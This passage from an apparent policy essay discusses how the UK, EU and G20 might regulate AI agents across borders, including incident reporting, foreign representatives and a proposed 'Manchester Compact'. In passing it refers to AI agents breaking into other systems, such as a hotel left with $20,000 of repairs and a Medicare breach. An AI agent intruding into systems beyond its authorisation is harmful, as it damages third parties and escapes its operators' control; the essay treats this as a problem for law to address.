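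A week later the government tabled an amendment to the bill to help it learn how AI security incidents happen. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that ministers will set the details in later regulations, after consulting industry. This is a useful compromise between speed and legal force, because once Parliament has created the power, ministers can change a reporting deadline or a definition without a new act. But Parliament examines such regulations less closely, and small firms cannot yet tell what they will cost.

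The EU's rules for the most capable models apply before any harm occurs, which is their main advantage over a lawsuit. A developer that failed to test whether its agents break into other systems could face a fine even if no victim complained. But the hotel would still have to pay for its $20,000 of repairs.

### Agents that cross borders

Suppose a user in Manchester uses an assistant from a Californian company to book a hotel room in Singapore through a website run from Amsterdam. British consumer law generally protects the user if the company offers its service in Britain. The EU AI Act can apply to foreign providers that sell in the EU, or whose systems produce output that people use there. Singapore's framework is voluntary but might influence what the hotel expects of the assistant. All four parties could follow their own countries' rules and still disagree about who pays for a mistake.

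According to the law firm Ashurst, the DRCF's March discussion paper notes that the growing difference between the British and EU approaches will significantly affect how companies plan compliance in both places. A large provider may build one product to the strictest standard and sell it everywhere, while a small one may leave a market where its revenue might not cover the legal costs. Governments could reduce this problem by accepting one another's test results and logs, even if they disagree about what should be classed as high-risk.

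Enforcement is harder when the company has no office or money in the victim's country. The EU requires many foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative inside the EU, which gives regulators someone to contact. Payment providers could similarly refuse credentials from any assistant whose provider has nobody legally responsible in the user's country. This would not stop an agent that breaks into a website without paying for anything.

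On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China, Australia and the EU, so an agreement could reach most of the companies that build leading models. But G20 declarations are not binding, and a text that all members can accept may be too vague to settle any of the cases above.

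Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September. Waiting makes some sense, because Britain cannot control an agent that a foreign company runs on foreign computers, and companies would prefer not to rebuild their products for each country. But negotiations could last for years, leaving British victims with no better claim than they have now.

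A country can impose some duties without waiting for an international agreement. For example, it can require companies based there to tell foreign victims when the companies' agents break into a system. Such a US law would have obliged OpenAI to warn Australia about the Medicare breach. The Manchester Compact could then include a request that each G20 member adopt the same duty and name an office to receive the warnings.
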